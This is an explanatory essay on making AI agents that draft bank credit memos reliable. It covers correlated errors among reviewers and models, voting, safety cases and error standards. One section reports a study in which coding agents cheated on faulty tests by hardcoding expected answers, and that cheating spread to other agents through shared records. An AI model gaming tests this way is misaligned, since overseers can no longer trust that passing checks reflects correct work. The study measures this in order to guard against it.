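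If the checker and the officer both catch 90% of the wrong figures and 10% of the weak reasoning, 41 errors get past them. If the officer instead catches 10% of the wrong figures and 90% of the weak reasoning, only 9 do. Each reviewer catches the same share of errors overall in both cases, but more than four times as many errors are released in the first. The bank should therefore choose safeguards with different weaknesses, even if one of them looks mediocre by itself.

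We can't tell which case applies from the separate error rates alone. In the radiology study, the rules and the model checker lowered the error rate from 19.4% to 13.2%, so they missed about 68% of errors. If a reviewer misses 70% of all the agent's errors, the final rate could be anywhere from 7.4% to 13.2%. It would be 13.2% if the reviewer caught only errors that the automatic checks had already caught.

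To find out, the bank could test every safeguard on the same planted errors and count how many get past all of them. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) gives a way to calculate a guaranteed minimum reliability from such joint measurements without assuming that failures are independent. In one four-stage pipeline, adding further joint measurements raised the guaranteed minimum from 24.6% to 41.2%. That is a large improvement, but the guarantee is still low without the independence assumption.

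### Separately written programs that fail together

In N-version programming, several teams separately write the same program, and a computer runs all the versions at once and uses the majority's answer. Engineers once hoped that the versions would fail independently, so that a bug in one would not change the majority's answer.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Each of 27 students at two American universities wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and was told not to discuss it with the others. Every program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran all 27 on a million more. Six programs never failed in those million tests, and the worst was right 99% of the time.

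If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates imply that two or more would have failed on about 126 tests. The actual number was 1,255, and on two tests eight programs failed together. About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, more than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is 0. Programs from different universities failed on the same tests, as did programs from the same university, and the most experienced real-time programmer made several of the same mistakes as others.

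Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently, not that it is useless. They also cautioned that their result might not extend to other programs.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. The agents used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of their programs passed the first 200 tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million further tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the programs contained the same geometrical mistake about the smallest circle that encloses three points.

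Voting still reduced failures, from 387 for the average program to 131 for the average group of three. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of the individual programs' failures. Without it, the average would have been about 173, so discarding that program alone would have brought most of the improvement.

### Language models that share mistakes

Models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. In a second collection, with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

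Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did accurate models from different companies. As models improve, a second model's answer may therefore become less independent of the first's. When a model graded other models' answers by comparing them with its own, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

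These figures measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong on the same question. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows the effect on voting more directly. It reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but a more popular wrong answer often won the vote.

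Two copies of the same model are even more likely to fail together. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran 18,000 tests in which one agent handed work to another and ordinary code judged the results. When both agents used the same model, both failed in 90.0% of the tests in which at least one failed. Giving the second agent a different model weakened this link, but choosing one from another supplier brought no clear further benefit. This gives the bank good reason not to check memos with the model that wrote them, but it is less clear that the checker must come from another supplier.

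The step that combines the answers can fail too. If $V$ is the chance that the combining step fails and $F$ is the chance that too many models fail for the vote to be right, the whole system fails with probability

$$V + (1 - V)F$$

Adding models can reduce $F$, but the system will fail at least as often as the combining step. In the chemicals test, Tunctürk and colleagues found that the vote was wrong in one run of 90, compared with none for GPT-5-mini, 7 of 87 for Gemini-2.5-Flash and 30 of 90 for a small local model. Voting protected against the worst model but was not clearly better than using the best one alone. They calculated that a 5% failure rate in the combining step would cancel most of the vote's advantage over Gemini. In the bank's system, the combining step is the code that collects the results of all the checks and determines whether a draft can go to the officer.

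### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also change one another's behaviour. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem that came with a faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The agent could report the fault or, against its instructions, cheat by writing code that produced the answer the test expected.

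When agents using the model gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then let agents see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record contained a cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. A bank that tested its agents one at a time would therefore not have discovered that seeing an accepted cheat could raise the rate from 7% to 94%.

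Catching the cheats did not fully stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw them in the record went on to cheat, even though nearly all the cheats were labelled "rejected". Agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the faulty test. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

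Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. All the tasks involved programming, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results may not carry over to credit memos. But if one agent finds that a memo passes a check when it cites the loan agreement for a date taken from the forecast, other agents that read the memo as an example may do the same. Errors in a hundred memos would then share one cause, and the 3/n rule, which treats each memo as an independent trial, would no longer apply.

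The bank can reduce this danger by keeping rejected drafts away from its agents and starting each memo in a new session. In Vaid's experiments, agents that had seen a cheat that was accepted went on to cheat on a new problem 70% of the time if they continued in the same conversation. The rate was 39% when a new agent took over with only written notes, close to the 32% for agents whose first problem came with an empty record.

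### Safety cases and new model versions

The claim that the bank's arrangement is safe enough needs more support than a single number. Engineers in other fields write a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Pan and colleagues propose a similar document for AI, called a reliability case. It states what the system is for, the conditions in which people may use it, what counts as a failure, the test results, how the organisation will monitor it, and the limits of the evidence.

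The bank's safety case might include these claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Effect of a new model version |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't release a memo by itself. | Inspection and tests of the harness | None, as long as the harness stays the same |
| Every figure marked as verified matches a source. | Tests of the rule-based checks | Small, though the model may phrase figures in ways the rules can't match |
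| Officers catch most serious errors. | Results for planted errors | Weaker evidence, since the new model may make different mistakes |
| Fewer than 1% of released memos contain a serious error. | 300 memos without a serious error | The bank needs a new sample. |

Writing the argument down lets a critic challenge each step. For example, an auditor could ask whether the planted errors resembled real ones, or whether the 300 memos included any new firms.

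Results from an old version are still useful, because its successor probably behaves similarly in many ways. But the bank can't tell how similarly without testing, and a model that is better on average may still be worse at reading loan agreements. At 20 memos a week, collecting a new sample of 300 takes 15 weeks. If the supplier replaced the model every four months, the bank would have adequate evidence for only about two weeks before the next version arrived. The bank could keep using an old version while testing the new one, but only if the supplier offers fixed versions.

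Monitoring after release adds evidence, provided the bank records how many memos it produced as well as how many errors it found. The bank also learns less from clustered errors than from the same number spread out evenly. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 occasions on which self-driving test cars in California left autonomous mode. Waymo's rate per mile appeared to be falling slightly, but it varied from month to month by more than chance would explain. Once the researchers allowed for this, they could not distinguish the trend from no change. A bank that finds five errors in one week and none in the next ten should be equally cautious about declaring an improvement.

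### Which standard to require

The bank also has to decide what error rate is acceptable. It could hold the agent to the failure rates required of safety-critical software, or to the error rate of the people who wrote the memos before.

The argument for the stricter standard is that an error does the same damage whatever kind of program made it, but nobody could show that an agent meets the aviation target. The 3/n rule would require three billion memos without an error, which would take officers almost three million years at 20 a week. The target also suits a program that makes ten decisions a second better than one that writes 1,000 memos a year. At that volume, an error rate of 0.1% means about one bad memo a year, which many banks could probably accept.

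Aviation's method of setting targets is more useful here than its specific number. Regulators sort failures by severity, from minor to catastrophic, and set a stricter target for each level. The bank could similarly tolerate a misspelt address in one memo out of 50 and set a far lower limit for missing loan conditions. Rabanser and colleagues add that the standard should rise with the agent's autonomy. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be useful to an officer who checks its work, but would be unacceptable if nobody checked it.

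Comparing the agent with people is useful because the bank has to choose between them. If officers make serious errors in 4% of memos and the agent with all its safeguards makes them in 2%, refusing to use the agent would leave the bank with more bad loans. However, few organisations know their own error rate, and it may be high, as it was for the clinicians whose notes all differed materially from the consultations. Measuring the difference is also expensive. To distinguish 4% from 2% by the usual statistical standards, experts would have to judge about 1,100 memos from officers and 1,100 from the agent, without knowing which were which.

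Even if one agent and ten officers have the same error rate, the consequences can differ, because the officers make different mistakes while the agent may make the same one in every memo. Mistakes can also repeat across an industry. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of the same applicants. When every employer used a randomly chosen language model to rank them, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been unrelated. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, but the result suggests what could happen to borrowers. If an officer wrongly turns down the furniture maker today, it can try another bank, but if most banks use similar models, the next one may make the same mistake.

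For the credit memo, matching the human error rate is therefore a sensible minimum standard, as long as the bank compares the whole system, including review, with its officers' past error rate. The bank should require a lower rate for errors that could recur across many memos. The strict standards of safety-critical engineering are realistic for the parts made of ordinary code, such as the check that keeps unsigned memos out of the loan record, because engineers can inspect and test that code and sometimes prove that it works.
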